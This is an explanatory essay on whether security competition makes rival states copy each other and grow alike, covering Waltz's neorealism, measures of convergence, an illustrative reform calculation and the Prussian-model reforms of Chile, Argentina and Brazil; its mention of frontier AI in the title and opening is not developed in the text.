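# Do Rival States Grow Alike? Military Copying, Convergence and Frontier AI

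## What does it mean for rival states to copy each other and grow alike?

The armed forces of two countries often resemble each other far more than the countries do. To explain this, many political scientists start from neorealism, the theory Kenneth Waltz stated in 1979, which holds that the structure of the international system shapes how states behave more than their internal character does. Neorealists expect states that fear each other to copy whatever works for their competitors, whether they are republics or dictatorships. That expectation is relevant to conscript armies and nuclear weapons, and today to the AI models that American and Chinese companies are racing to build.

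In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them, rather than disorder. Security competition is the rivalry that results, in which each state arms or reforms because it fears what others could do to it. States worry about what others can do before what they intend, so a neighbour's new weapon causes alarm even if the neighbour has made no threat. Regime type is the kind of government a state has, such as a democracy, a one-party state or a personal dictatorship. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on Waltz give the neorealist prediction as "greater unity of conduct than of culture, regime, history". Their telling example is revolutionary governments, which adopt their competitors' military practices even where these conflict with their own ideology.

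Emulation is the deliberate copying of another state's practice, organisation or technology. Dreyfus (2020), in *Russian Special Operations Forces*, borrows Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff's definition, "importing new tools and ways of war through imitation of other military organizations", and observes that researchers have mostly applied it to allies. Copying a rival is harder because a rival does not send instructors. Some writers on public policy, such as Holzinger and Knill (2005) in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, reserve "emulation" for copying out of a desire to conform rather than a search for what works. The wider sense suits the study of rivals better because it leaves the motive open to investigation. It still excludes force, so the client kingdoms on which Napoleon imposed the French military system did not emulate France.

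Convergence is a shrinking difference between states over time. Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, defines it as an increase in similarity "regardless of the causal processes", so finding that two states have grown alike does not explain why they did. The usual test is whether the standard deviation, a measure of spread, has fallen. Suppose one state has 1,000 modern tanks and its rival has 200, and ten years later they have 2,000 and 1,200. The gap is still 800, so by this measure they have moved in the same direction without converging. By ratio they have converged, because a lead of five to one has become a lead of less than two to one. Both measures are valid, so anyone who reports convergence has to state which one they used. Holzinger and Knill add that convergence can have a direction, since countries can become equally alike by adopting strict rules or lax ones.

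### What a state can copy

A state can copy a rival's equipment (ships, guns and aircraft), its organisation (how the rival recruits, trains, promotes and commands), its doctrine (its principles for fighting) or its goals (what it wants to achieve by force). Similarity in one is weak evidence of similarity in the others.

Similar equipment is the easiest likeness to see and probably the least informative. The Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, as the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* points out, but this reveals little about their relative power. *Imitation Game*, Laksmana's (2019) dissertation on how Indonesia and Japan borrowed from Western armies, argues that imported arms achieve almost nothing unless the buyer also changes how it organises, trains and employs its troops. A state can also copy doctrine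 without copying equipment or goals. Laksmana cites the European commanders in eighteenth-century North America who did best because they learned forest warfare from the Indians. They adopted a way of fighting but kept their own political aims.

Goals are probably the hardest to copy. Knill reports an argument by the political scientist Peter Hall that governments can adjust the instruments of a policy without changing anyone's beliefs, whereas its guiding ideas are part of what decision-makers take for granted. Other scholars dispute this as a general rule. But there is a simpler reason to expect military rivals to have similar means and opposed ends, which is that each wants to be able to defeat the other. Rivals also sometimes pursue the same goal by different means. Two states may both want to control the same stretch of sea, and one may build aircraft carriers while the other builds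 missiles to sink them.

A state can also copy the form of a practice without matching its performance. Holzinger and Knill distinguish policy outputs (what governments adopt) from outcomes (what the policy achieves), and call adoption "a poor predictor" of implementation. Laksmana's two cases show how wide the gap can be. During the Cold War the United States trained thousands of Indonesian officers, but Washington treated the training as a tool against communism and had little interest in remaking the army. Only about 16% of the 677 army generals Laksmana counted had any American education or training, and it did not correlate significantly with career success. The army's own schools stressed ideological coherence and non-military duties, and American ideas appeared only patchily in its major operations.

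Between 1868 and 1912, Japan hired Western instructors under commercial contracts and so kept control of what they taught. Roughly half of its 684 generals and admirals had some background in Western studies, and that background predicted who would retire at the highest ranks. By the war with China in the mid-1890s, the Western model had spread through the whole military. The two countries differed in much besides how they managed officers' careers, and Laksmana uses the comparison to check whether a theory is plausible, not to prove it. The comparison does show why a list of training courses is a poor measure of emulation. Manuals can be a poor measure too, since an army may rewrite its formal doctrine and go on working as before.

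### What a state can do when a rival pulls ahead

Horowitz says rivals face a choice at what he calls the demonstration point, when a first mover's action makes an innovation's potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. A rival can then respond in several ways.

- It can copy the innovation, which in Horowitz's account means taking up the organisational practice along with the technology.
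- It can offset, answering the rival's strength with a different means.
- It can find allies. Scholars call this external balancing, in contrast to the internal balancing by which, as McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, explains, states build up their own capabilities.
- It can step aside, either by declaring itself neutral or by joining the stronger side, which the literature calls bandwagoning.
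- It can do nothing, or much less than the danger seems to warrant.

The last of these, which scholars call underbalancing, need not come from a failure to see the threat. *State capacity, military modernisation and balancing*, a study centred on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, proposes that even a capable state may turn its resources into military strength only under further conditions.

A state can also change how it responds to a rival. For decades China met the United States Navy with what Liou, Musgrave and Daniel, in *The Imitation Game*, call asymmetric technologies, meaning ones unlike the American ones. Then it began to build aircraft carriers. China was responding in the earlier period too, by offsetting, but a researcher who compared the two fleets then would have found little likeness and might have concluded that competition was not pushing China to respond. The same fear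 can therefore make rivals more or less alike, depending on how they respond, which complicates any test that looks only at the result.

### How rivals come to look alike

If two rivals end up with similar forces, one may have copied the other, or each may have copied the other in turn. Both may have copied a third country, as two South American neighbours might each hire German officers, and so resemble each other because both resemble Germany. Or they may have separately solved the same problem with the same knowledge. Holzinger and Knill compare this last route to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm, each responding to the rain rather than imitating the others. They quote the political scientist Colin Bennett's warning against inferring that similarities between countries have a cross-border cause.

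Their definition of separate problem-solving requires that governments know nothing of each other's choices. Military rivals almost never meet that condition, because they spy on each other. For rivals, it is better to ask whether a state would have done much the same thing, at much the same time, if its rival had not. Four kinds of evidence help to answer that question.

| Evidence | One rival copied the other | Both copied a third country | Each solved the problem separately |
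|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The follower starts after it learns of the rival's success | Both start after the third country's success | Both start when the problem or the necessary knowledge appears |
| Documents | Reports on the rival and orders to match it | Contracts, manuals and training missions from the third country | Planners argue from their own needs and trials |
| Flaws | The rival's mistakes reappear | The third country's mistakes appear in both | Each makes its own mistakes |
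| States without a rival | Few adopt the practice | They adopt it if they look to the same model | They adopt it if they face the same problem |

Timing is more useful for ruling out copying than for proving it. If a state's programme was under way before news of its rival's could have reached it, the similarity has another source. The fact that a state came second is weaker evidence of copying, because it may have been heading for the same result on its own, only more slowly or with less money.

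Emulation leaves many documents, and these can establish whether a state intended to copy another. Laksmana lists the usual channels of direct contact as attachés who report on foreign forces, officers who study abroad and missions of foreign instructors. Rivals rely instead on intelligence reports and captured equipment. The documents can mislead, however. Holzinger and Knill note that governments sometimes cite foreign examples to justify conclusions they have already reached, and a general who wants a new weapon has reason to tell the treasury that the enemy has one.

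Shared flaws are in some ways the best evidence of copying. Rivals may reach the same sound solution independently because the problem demands it, but they are much less likely to arrive independently at the same arbitrary dimension, pointless component or error in a manual. A shared flaw doesn't show which rival had it first, or whether both took it from somewhere else, so researchers also need to know when it appeared in each state.

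States without a serious rival help show whether security competition caused the copying, while the other evidence bears on whether copying took place. If these states take up a practice as readily as states under threat do, then fashion, salesmanship or usefulness may explain its spread just as well as fear does. A single such state proves little, since it may have copied in case a rival appeared later.

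### The claim and what would count against it

The claim to test is that security competition pushes rival states, whatever their regime type, to copy each other's successful practices and so grow alike. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, gives the neorealist version: the international system compels states to adopt similar strategies, chiefly balancing and emulation, or risk elimination. He observes that states do not always copy the leaders promptly or uniformly, and that a vulnerable state may instead counter the leaders' practices with its own innovation. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (2019) similarly criticizes realists for long assuming that military technology spreads fairly smoothly among the great powers, when in practice states that try to catch up face serious obstacles.

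The claim becomes impossible to refute if copying and offsetting both confirm it and a state that has done neither is treated as merely late. In a published exchange of letters that includes Rosato and Parent, Davide Fiammenghi asks scholars to refine Waltz's hypotheses so that evidence could prove them false. Offsetting has to count as an exception to the narrower claim about copying, even though it may be a good response to danger.

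Several findings would weigh against the claim that rival states copy each other and grow alike. The most direct would be that a state faced a dangerous rival, could see that the rival's practice worked, had the money and organisation to adopt it, and still declined for a generation. A delay of a few years would mean little, since fleets and officer corps take that long to build. The claim would also be weaker if regime type were a better predictor of which states copy than the level of threat, or if states without rivals adopted the same practices just as fast. If rivals grew alike because they faced the same problem, the convergence would be real but copying would not be its cause. And if rivals matched each other's uniforms, organisation charts and weapons but not what their forces could do with them, the claim would hold only for appearances. Neorealists need much more than that, because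 a state that copies in order to survive has to match what its rival's forces can do.

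## Why does neorealism expect competition to make states alike?

Waltz made the argument in the fourth and sixth chapters of *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wanted to explain why relations between states keep producing the same results, especially balances of power, even though their governments differ so much. The MIT lecture notes, *Notes on Waltz*, compare his method with that of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who drew large conclusions about government from the premises that people want to stay alive, cannot be sure of each other's motives and are roughly equal. Waltz needs only two premises, that no authority stands above states and that states want to survive.

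### From anarchy to imitation

A province can specialise in growing wheat because the national government will defend it, but a state that disbanded its army to grow more wheat would be relying on its neighbours' goodwill. States therefore provide for their own security, which Waltz calls self-help. Each keeps its own army, raises its own taxes and tries not to depend on others for vital supplies. As a result, states perform much the same tasks even before any of them has copied another, though they may perform them very differently.

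Neorealism expects states to copy each other because security is relative. If one state learns to mobilise its army in two weeks instead of four, its neighbour becomes less safe, even though the neighbour's own army has not changed. The neighbour can expect to give way in disputes, lose territory or, in the worst case, lose its independence. Waltz writes that "if some do relatively well, others will emulate them or fall by the wayside". His argument requires only that a few states do well, by design or by luck, and that the others suffer if they fail to keep up, so it does not assume that leaders are clever.

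This does not explain why a lagging state should copy instead of inventing something of its own. One reason, from Posen's (2022) *Hypotheses on the implications of the Ukraine-Russia war*, is that copying a proven practice costs less than innovating. An innovator pays for its failed experiments as well as its successes, and states that stay out of a war can learn from it while the combatants bear the losses. Waltz shows that a lagging state has to respond to its rival, but to conclude that the response will resemble the rival's practice, he must also assume that this practice is best for the follower, whose geography, income and allies may be different.

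### Competition and socialization

Waltz describes two ways in which the system makes its members more alike. He explains one of them, competition, by analogy with firms in a market. Each firm seeks its own profit, and none is trying to make the industry uniform. But a firm that finds a cheaper way to make shoes will undersell the others, which then have to match its costs or come close. After some years the surviving firms make shoes in much the same way, and an economist could have predicted this without knowing anything about their owners. Selection, meaning the elimination or decline of those that fail to adapt, would produce this likeness even if no firm ever looked at another. In practice, both firms and states watch their rivals and copy them to avoid failing.

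Socialization depends on how a group reacts to members who behave differently. A member who finds the group's norms irksome may conform under ridicule or may leave, and either way the group becomes more uniform. Waltz also uses the example of the couple in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, who provoke each other until both behave in ways that neither controls. States feel this pressure mostly because they need to deal with one another. A government that scorns diplomatic custom will find it harder to get loans, trade and allies.

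Waltz treats competition and socialization as aspects of a single process, but they should spread different practices. A state under competitive pressure has reason to copy what wins wars and to drop it once it stops winning them. A state that wants acceptance may adopt whatever respected states do, whether or not it is useful.

Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, observes that scholars have often overlooked the analogy between states and firms, and contrasts it with the more familiar one between states and individuals in a state of nature. The analogy with firms matters more to the question of likeness, because Hobbes's individuals have good reason to fear each other but do not become alike as a result.

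The analogy also suggests why the likeness should be incomplete. There are only a few great powers, so they resemble large firms in an oligopoly more than farmers in a wheat market. A wheat farmer has to accept the market price, but a large car maker can cut its prices, redesign its cars or come to terms with a competitor, and economists have known since the 1930s that they cannot say for certain which it will do. Great powers can also choose among different responses to competition.

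### Waltz's own examples

Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Observers gave much of the credit to its general staff, specially trained officers who spent peacetime planning mobilisation, railway movements and campaigns. Waltz writes that the major continental powers and Japan quickly imitated it, but Britain and the United States did not. He takes this as a sign that the two were outside the immediate arena of competition. This is plausible because Britain had the Channel and the largest navy in the world, and the United States had an ocean on either side and weak neighbours.

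The sequence fits copying, because the imitators moved after the victories. The later history of the two exceptions fits less well. The United States Congress created a general staff in 1903, and Britain began to set one up in 1904. Britain may have been reacting to the rise of Germany, but no foreign army threatened the United States in 1903. Both countries had recently mismanaged a war, the Americans against Spain in 1898 and the British against the Boers in South Africa from 1899. In the American case at least, embarrassment seems to have prompted the reform, rather than the danger that Waltz emphasizes.

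His naval example is Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who persuaded the German government at the turn of the century to build a fleet of battleships. Tirpitz argued that Germany could challenge Britain at sea only with a doctrine and weapons like Britain's. This is a rare case where the reasoning for copying a rival is on record, but it is weaker evidence that Germany had to copy. French naval writers had already recommended raiding British trade with cruisers and torpedo boats, and in the First World War German submarines seriously alarmed London while the battleships spent most of their time in harbour. Tirpitz was also an admiral asking for ships, so he had his own reasons to favour the British example.

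Waltz's example of socialization is the early Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks began by preaching world revolution and flouting the conventions of diplomacy. Leon Trotsky, their first foreign minister, expected to issue some revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. By 1922 the government needed trade and recognition, and it sent Trotsky's successor, Georgy Chicherin, to a European conference at Genoa. Lenin advised him to avoid big words. Chicherin bargained like any other diplomat and signed a treaty with Germany, an ideological enemy and fellow outcast.

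Genoa is probably Waltz's best example, because Bolshevik ideology opposed conforming to other states' diplomacy. But the Soviet leaders adopted only the manners and bargaining of other states. They kept their own aims and went on funding foreign communist parties through the Communist International until 1943. A neorealist can accept this, because Waltz's prediction is about how states behave.

### Similar, not identical

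Waltz's claim is narrower than his critics sometimes allow. He says that asking his theory to explain a particular decision is like asking the law of gravity to explain the path of a falling leaf. On pages 122 to 124 he says that states in similar positions should behave similarly but not identically. How a state responds also depends on its internal character, so predicting its response would take the equivalent of a theory of the firm as well as a theory of the market. He calls his predictions indeterminate, and he does not specify which practices states will copy, how closely or how soon.

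In 2000 Waltz argued that nuclear weapons had changed how some states provide for their security, but that international politics was still a self-help arena. He predicts that competing states will behave similarly but offers no measure of similarity, so it is unclear whether two rival armies are alike if one keeps its conscripts for two years and the other for three. Nor does he always separate the expectation that every threatened state will act to restore the balance of power from the expectation that competitors will come to look the same. These can conflict, because a state can restore the balance by offsetting a rival's strengths instead of copying them.

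### When states copy, and whom

João Resende-Santos, a political scientist, tried to fill in the missing predictions in a 1996 article and then a book. *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos, 2007) keeps Waltz's starting point and asks why countries imitate one another's military systems, with Chile, Argentina and Brazil as the test cases. *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol, 2022), a study of post-Soviet Russia, summarises the three options that Resende-Santos gives a threatened state that relies on its own resources. The state can innovate, changing its organisation and doctrine radically. It can emulate, which on a large scale means restructuring the whole military over years or decades. Or it can add more troops, arms and money. Resende-Santos calls this last option "offsetting" and finds it the most common of the three. This use of the word is narrower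 than answering a rival's strength with a different means.

In this theory, the greater the external threat, the sooner a state begins to copy and the more of its military it rebuilds. The most exposed states should therefore start first, and states should speed up their reforms when a rival builds up its forces and let them lapse when the rival weakens. States copy the militaries that have proven successful, and the best proof is victory in a major war. Those that had been copying a defeated army should switch to copying the victor's, whatever they think of the victor's government.

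Japan's choice of model only partly fits the theory. After 1870 the theory predicts that Japan would copy Germany, yet a French military mission worked in Japan from 1872 to 1880. The Japanese army did turn to German instruction, but its best-known German adviser, Jakob Meckel, arrived only in 1885. The theory predicted the right model, but fifteen years too early. Part of the reason may be that victories are hard to interpret. Small professional armies had won wars too. Prussia had a general staff, universal conscription, good railways, a breech-loading rifle in 1866 and excellent artillery in 1870, and its opponents made serious mistakes, so a state copying Prussia had to guess which of these had mattered.

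Defeat needs more careful treatment than Resende-Santos gives it. He treats a state's own poor military performance as a rise in the threat it faces, whereas Dall'Agnol treats such failures, which he calls "proven ineffectiveness", as a separate cause. Russia attempted military reform in 1992, 1997 and 2003 without transforming its forces, then carried out its largest reorganisation since 1918 from 2008. The First Chechen War of 1994 to 1996 was a disaster for the army but did not lead to major reform. Dall'Agnol attributes this to Russia's nuclear arsenal, which still compensated for its weak conventional forces, and to the state's inability to raise the resources. Reform succeeded once a possible threat to the nuclear balance coincided with a demonstrated failure and a state able to mobilise resources.

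Four attempts in one country cannot establish a three-part rule, particularly one fitted to those same attempts. Separating failure from threat is still useful. Researchers can date a failed campaign, but they often have to infer the level of threat, and if failure counts as threat, any reform that follows a defeat will seem to confirm the theory. The separation also better explains why the United States created a general staff after a badly run war, even though it had no dangerous neighbour.

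### A worked example

Colin Elman, another political scientist, tried to combine rival explanations of military copying in his doctoral dissertation, *The Logic of Emulation*. According to a review of it in *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为*, a Chinese article on elites and military imitation, Elman argued that a state's response depends on the threat and opportunity in the new practice, the quality of the state's information about it, and the likelihood and intensity of war. The short calculation that follows uses invented numbers to illustrate much of this logic.

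Let w be the chance of war in a given year, d0 the chance of defeat without reform, d1 the chance of defeat with reform, L the loss that defeat would bring and C the yearly cost of reform, in the same units as L. Without reform, the state's expected yearly loss is w × d0 × L. With reform it is w × d1 × L, plus C. Reform is therefore worth its cost when

w × (d0 − d1) × L > C

Suppose that d0 is 0.6, d1 is 0.4, L is 100 and C is 1. A state with a 10% yearly chance of war gains 0.10 × 0.2 × 100 = 2.0 from reform, which exceeds C, so it reforms. A state with a 2% chance gains only 0.4 and does not. With these numbers, a state gains from reform only if its yearly chance of war is above 5%. The two states may have the same money, information and kind of government, and choose differently only because one faces more danger. This is the neorealist claim in its purest form.

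Suppose that reform also carries a domestic political cost of 1.5, perhaps because the ruler fears that a professional officer corps will stage a coup. The total cost rises to 2.5, and the state with a 10% chance of war no longer reforms. It would still reform if the chance of war rose above 12.5%, the new dividing line. Regime type could matter here if the political cost is higher under some kinds of government. If the chance of war starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point a year, the state without the political cost passes its dividing line after three years and the state with it after ten and a half. For more than seven years, a researcher would see one state copying and the other apparently refusing, although both were weighing the same danger in the same way.

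The inequality compares reform only with doing nothing. Suppose the state can also buy more of what it already has, at a yearly cost of 0.4, which lowers its chance of defeat to 0.45. The expected yearly totals, again leaving out the political cost, are as follows.

| Yearly chance of war | Do nothing | Buy more of the same | Reform on the rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
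| 10% | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 9.4 | 9.0 |

The safest state does nothing, the state in the middle enlarges its existing army, and only the most endangered one copies. This matches Resende-Santos's prediction that the scale of reform rises with the threat, and it suggests why expansion is more common than emulation. When expansion is an option, a state copies only if the chance of war exceeds 12%. Adding the political cost of 1.5 to reform raises that threshold to 42%. Domestic resistance therefore matters far more when a ruler can cheaply buy more guns instead, because the danger may never be great enough to make the ruler accept a professional officer corps.

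No government knows its own w or d0, and researchers know them even less well. Someone who already knows which states reformed can always choose values that make the inequality match what happened.

### States rarely die

Selection works only if some competitors fail. In a market, thousands of firms go bankrupt, and the survivors come to share the habits that kept them solvent. Waltz knew that states fail far less often. He asked which were more likely to exist in a century, states such as the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or firms such as Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson. He bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda. The Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later, but no rival conquered it.

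The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied two centuries of conquest and annexation in *State Death* (2007). About half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, so elimination was once a real danger. Fazal found that the states most likely to die were buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Their location put them at greater risk than any failure to modernise did. Violent state death has become rare since 1945, which Fazal attributes to an international norm against conquest that the United States has upheld.

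The history of the great powers does not fit selection neatly either. Austria-Hungary copied Prussia's methods, as Waltz expected, and introduced universal conscription two years after Prussia defeated it in 1866, but it still disappeared in 1918. The United States copied late and became the strongest state in the world. With so few great powers, a single war or an accident of geography can outweigh any advantage from a better staff system.

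Neorealists can answer that the mechanism does not require states to be eliminated. Defeated states lose territory, money and prestige, and their leaders often lose office or their lives, so fear of defeat may be enough to make governments imitate. L in the inequality can stand for these losses as well as for extinction. This reply saves the argument for emulation but gives up much of the argument from selection, and with it Waltz's assurance that the result does not depend on leaders behaving sensibly. If few states are eliminated, likeness has to come from governments that notice a danger and respond to it, and they can misjudge it or put their own survival in office first. The reply also implies that states with secure borders or a nuclear deterrent should copy less urgently, because their L or their w is smaller.

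### Can the claim fail?

The other difficulty is that neorealists can explain away any state that does not copy. They can say it was outside the arena of competition, as Waltz said of Britain and the United States. They can also say that internal conditions got in the way, which is roughly Taliaferro's amendment to the theory: he adds a state's ability to extract resources from its society. Either explanation may be true in a given case. But if a researcher decides that a state was outside the arena because it did not copy, the theory can never be proved wrong.

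Waltz conceded that when states fail to adopt successful practices, it is too easy to blame forces outside the theory. He proposed harder tests, using cases in which states did what the theory expects despite strong reasons not to. For example, republican France and autocratic Russia formalized their alliance in 1894. After 1945, the United States dismantled an enormous military machine and then rearmed. In the same years, the Soviet Union kept about three million men under arms and pursued a costly new technology, although the country was in ruins. Genoa is another example.

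These are good tests of whether states balance against danger. They are much less useful for testing whether states grow alike, because a state can form an alliance or rearm without coming to resemble its enemy. Among Waltz's hard cases, only Genoa bears directly on conformity, and there the Bolsheviks adopted a style of negotiation. Waltz also picked cases in which states had behaved as he expected, so they cannot show how many states under similar pressure did something else. To find that out, a researcher has to choose states by the danger they faced, judged from things like contested borders, recent wars and the size of a neighbour's army, and only then look at whether and when they copied.

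## How did Chile, Argentina and Brazil come to copy European armies?

Resende-Santos's three test cases, Chile, Argentina and Brazil, were neighbours that had long quarrelled and, until late in the nineteenth century, had weak armies. Recruiters filled the ranks by seizing men in villages and poor districts, and a saying of the time was "If you want more volunteers, send more chains". According to *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America*, the Argentine war ministry reported in 1893 that only 30 of about 1,400 army officers had graduated from an academy or had advanced training. In Brazil, the militias of São Paulo and Minas Gerais gradually became better armed than the federal army. By 1920 all three countries had conscription, staff schools and large stocks of German rifles.

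### The Prussian system and France's copy of it

The Prussian army that South Americans admired grew out of reforms made after Napoleon routed Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt in 1806 (Molina Lizana 2025, *Ser más que parecer*). Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau opened officers' careers to merit instead of noble birth, introduced exams for senior ranks, and set up a permanent general staff and a war school. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Arms and States in Nineteenth-Century South America*, adds that Prussia borrowed heavily from Napoleon's own innovations.

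By 1871 a German conscript served about three years with a regiment, four in the reserve and five in the Landwehr, a militia of older trained men. The government could therefore keep a moderate number of men in barracks and call up several times as many within weeks. Each army corps recruited, trained and mobilised in its own district, so most reservists reported to a depot near home. The general staff took the best graduates of the war academy. Under Helmuth von Moltke, its chief from 1857, commanders received plans in outline and decided the details as the fighting developed. Resende-Santos calls this kind of army, with short-service conscripts, trained reserves and a professional general staff, a mass army.

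Before 1870, France relied on long-serving soldiers and had few trained reserves. It chose conscripts by lot, and a man who drew an unlucky number could pay a substitute. After Prussia defeated France, the French parliament made service compulsory in principle in 1872, although some men served five years and others a year or less. France opened a staff college in 1876 and later built a permanent general staff. It did this without hiring German instructors, as Svartman (2016) points out in *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estadunidense*. By the 1880s the French and German systems had so much in common that Resende-Santos finds it hard to tell what was peculiar to either, so he concentrates on conscription and the general staff, where they differed most.

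A South American government that hired French officers in the 1890s was therefore importing a system that was already partly Prussian. Similarity between two armies is thus weak evidence of which country either one copied, but contracts with foreign instructors are conclusive. Resende-Santos argues that, because these governments hired Europeans to direct their reforms, there is little need to worry about how faithful the copies were. That is reasonable when asking whether they copied, but less so when asking whether they gained what the original army had.

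### Chile goes first

In the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, Chile defeated Peru and Bolivia, took the nitrate deserts of the Atacama and left Bolivia without a coast. The victory made Chile richer but no safer, because Peru and Bolivia wanted their land back and Chile still had border disputes with Argentina. According to the historian Andrew Kirkendall's review of Resende-Santos, quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies*, the Chileans began to reform before the war had ended because they feared a war with Argentina. They had also seen their own army struggle with supply and replace several commanders.

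Guillermo Matta, Chile's envoy in Berlin, first approached a Bavarian captain named Halder, but they could not agree on terms. In 1885 Matta hired Emil Körner, a Prussian captain who had fought in the wars of 1866 and 1870. Körner found that the Military School in Santiago taught 32 civilian subjects and 14 military ones, none of them in the third or fourth year. In 1887 he helped to shorten the course from six years to four and founded the War Academy, Latin America's first institution for advanced officer training.

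Resende-Santos (2007), in *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914*, treats Körner's arrival as the start of a "root and branch remaking" of the Chilean army. Ibarrola Zamora (2006), in *Las reformas de las fuerzas chilenas de tierra*, disagrees, with good evidence from the late 1880s. The government hired Körner while it was also hiring French teachers for its trade and agricultural schools and French and Belgian engineers for public works. The army's new journal carried no serious debate about which foreign model to adopt, and about a fifth of its contents were translations from French. The war minister of 1884 wanted gradual improvement. The War Academy cost 8,000 pesos a year, which the ministry found by cutting places at the Military School from 115 to 80, and the academy's teachers had to review arithmetic with their first students. President José Manuel Balmaceda's generals had their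 own reform plans, which did not follow the Prussian example.

This changed in 1891, when Congress rebelled against Balmaceda. Körner slipped away to the north and helped train the rebel army, which won the civil war in two battles that August. The victors let him reorganise the army for nearly two decades. If Ibarrola Zamora is right, Chile began copying Prussia on a large scale because the side Körner had joined took power. Fear of Argentina cannot explain that, but it helps explain how much Chile then spent. The border dispute worsened in the 1890s and brought the two countries close to war several times between 1898 and 1902. During those years Chile bought Krupp artillery and 100,000 Mauser rifles, began sending officers to Germany and, in 1900, introduced universal military service.

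### Chile's neighbours respond

For about a decade, Argentina kept its old army while Chile's grew. Resende-Santos (2007), in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, notes that money was not the obstacle, since Argentina was among the richest countries in the world and its economy grew by an estimated 5% a year between 1870 and 1914. The government began by buying weapons, which Resende-Santos finds is the most common response to danger. It acquired 60,000 Mauser rifles in 1889 and so much equipment in 1894 that a senior officer boasted it could "burn half of Chile".

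Argentine attitudes changed in the second half of the 1890s. "It is no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past," the war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned in 1896. Two years later the journalist Ernesto Quesada complained of Argentine negligence toward the "Chilean hordes". Many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its ties to Chile, but in 1899 their government hired a German mission anyway. If it had only wanted to show displeasure with Germany, it would have turned to France instead.

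Argentina passed its conscription law in December 1901. Hernán Cornut describes how it worked in a chapter of *Fuerzas Armadas, fronteras y territorios en Sudamérica en el siglo XX* (2021), edited by Arias Neto, da Silva Rodrigues and Soprano. Men served between six months and two years and stayed liable for the regular army until they were 28. They then passed into the National Guard until 40 and the Territorial Guard until 45. These three tiers, 25 years of obligation in all, followed the German pattern. The law also divided the country into seven military regions, each meant to grow into a full division in wartime. The Chamber of Deputies had debated the options in secret session that September, during the crisis with Chile. Six days after the law passed, the Chamber met in secret again to approve more money for the army and navy. Cornut concludes that the crisis influenced the law but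 was not its only cause.

How long Argentina delayed depends on when Chile began to copy. If Chile started in 1885, Argentina took fourteen years to hire its own mission, which is slow for a rich country with a long border with Chile. If Chile started in earnest only after 1891, the delay was about eight years. Ibarrola Zamora's account therefore weakens the neorealist explanation of Chile's copying but strengthens the neorealist explanation of Argentina's.

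Peru, which had lost territory to Chile, hired a French mission in 1895, a few years before Argentina turned to Germany. Thirty-three French officers taught in Peru's military schools between 1896 and 1914. Bolivia hired a French mission in 1905 and a German one in 1910. Colombia, Ecuador and Venezuela brought in Chilean officers to teach the Prussian system, though none of the three had a serious quarrel with Chile.

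The rivals did not hire instructors from each other. Svartman observes that weaker countries tend to copy the leading military powers and avoid copying their neighbours. In South America, rivalry gave governments a reason to reform their armies, and they took the model from Europe. Argentina did copy Chile's decision to hire Germans, but the two armies came to look alike mainly because both were copying Germany rather than each other.

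### Why Brazil came last and chose France

Brazil was the slowest of the three to reform, even though its first two presidents after the monarchy fell in 1889 were soldiers who knew how weak the army was. Kirkendall blames civilian politicians, who had long distrusted the military, and the state governments, which were strong enough to prevent conscription. Congress passed a conscription law in 1908, but the army did not hold its first draft lottery until 1916.

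Brazil bought several hundred thousand Mauser rifles in the early 1900s and sent groups of officers to train with German regiments between 1906 and 1912. The officers came back enthusiastic, and their colleagues called them the "young Turks" after the reforming officers of the Ottoman Empire. President Hermes da Fonseca, a marshal, negotiated with Berlin for a full military mission, but the outbreak of war in 1914 prevented it, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. The plan had met opposition before the war. Svartman reports that even the reformers disagreed about putting Brazilian officers under foreigners, and that French diplomats worked against the plan with help from a civilian elite that admired French culture. Some commanders of distant garrisons did not want training at all, and one officer of the period recalled them telling new lieutenants, "We are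 a family. We don't want problems."

Brazil was also in less danger than the other two. It had settled most of its borders by negotiation, and its rivalry with Argentina was sharpest at sea, where the two raced to buy battleships from about 1908. A neorealist would therefore expect Brazil to reform its army last. A historian of Brazilian politics would expect the same, given the distrust of soldiers and the power of Brazil's states, so the delay is poor evidence for either explanation.

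Brazil signed with France for a military mission in 1919, and the young Turks themselves supported it in their journal, *A Defesa Nacional*. Domingos Neto (2007), in *Gamelin, the Army Modernizer*, a study of French army archives, notes that the Brazilian Congress had ordered the hiring of a French mission in 1917, about a year before Germany's defeat. The timing therefore does not fit neatly with Resende-Santos's theory, which predicts a switch to the victor's model. Brazil declared war on Germany in October 1917. After the war the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to send military missions abroad or export arms, so in 1919 Brazil could not lawfully have obtained a German mission even if it had wanted one.

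Argentina and Chile are a better test of the theory, because their armies had already copied Germany's when it lost the First World War. Neither switched to the French system. Argentina kept buying Krupp weapons through intermediaries, and Molina Lizana writes that Chile's period of reform under German influence lasted almost sixty years. By 1918 both countries had German-style officers, manuals and rifles, which would have been expensive to replace. Brazil, which had invested least in the German model, did switch.

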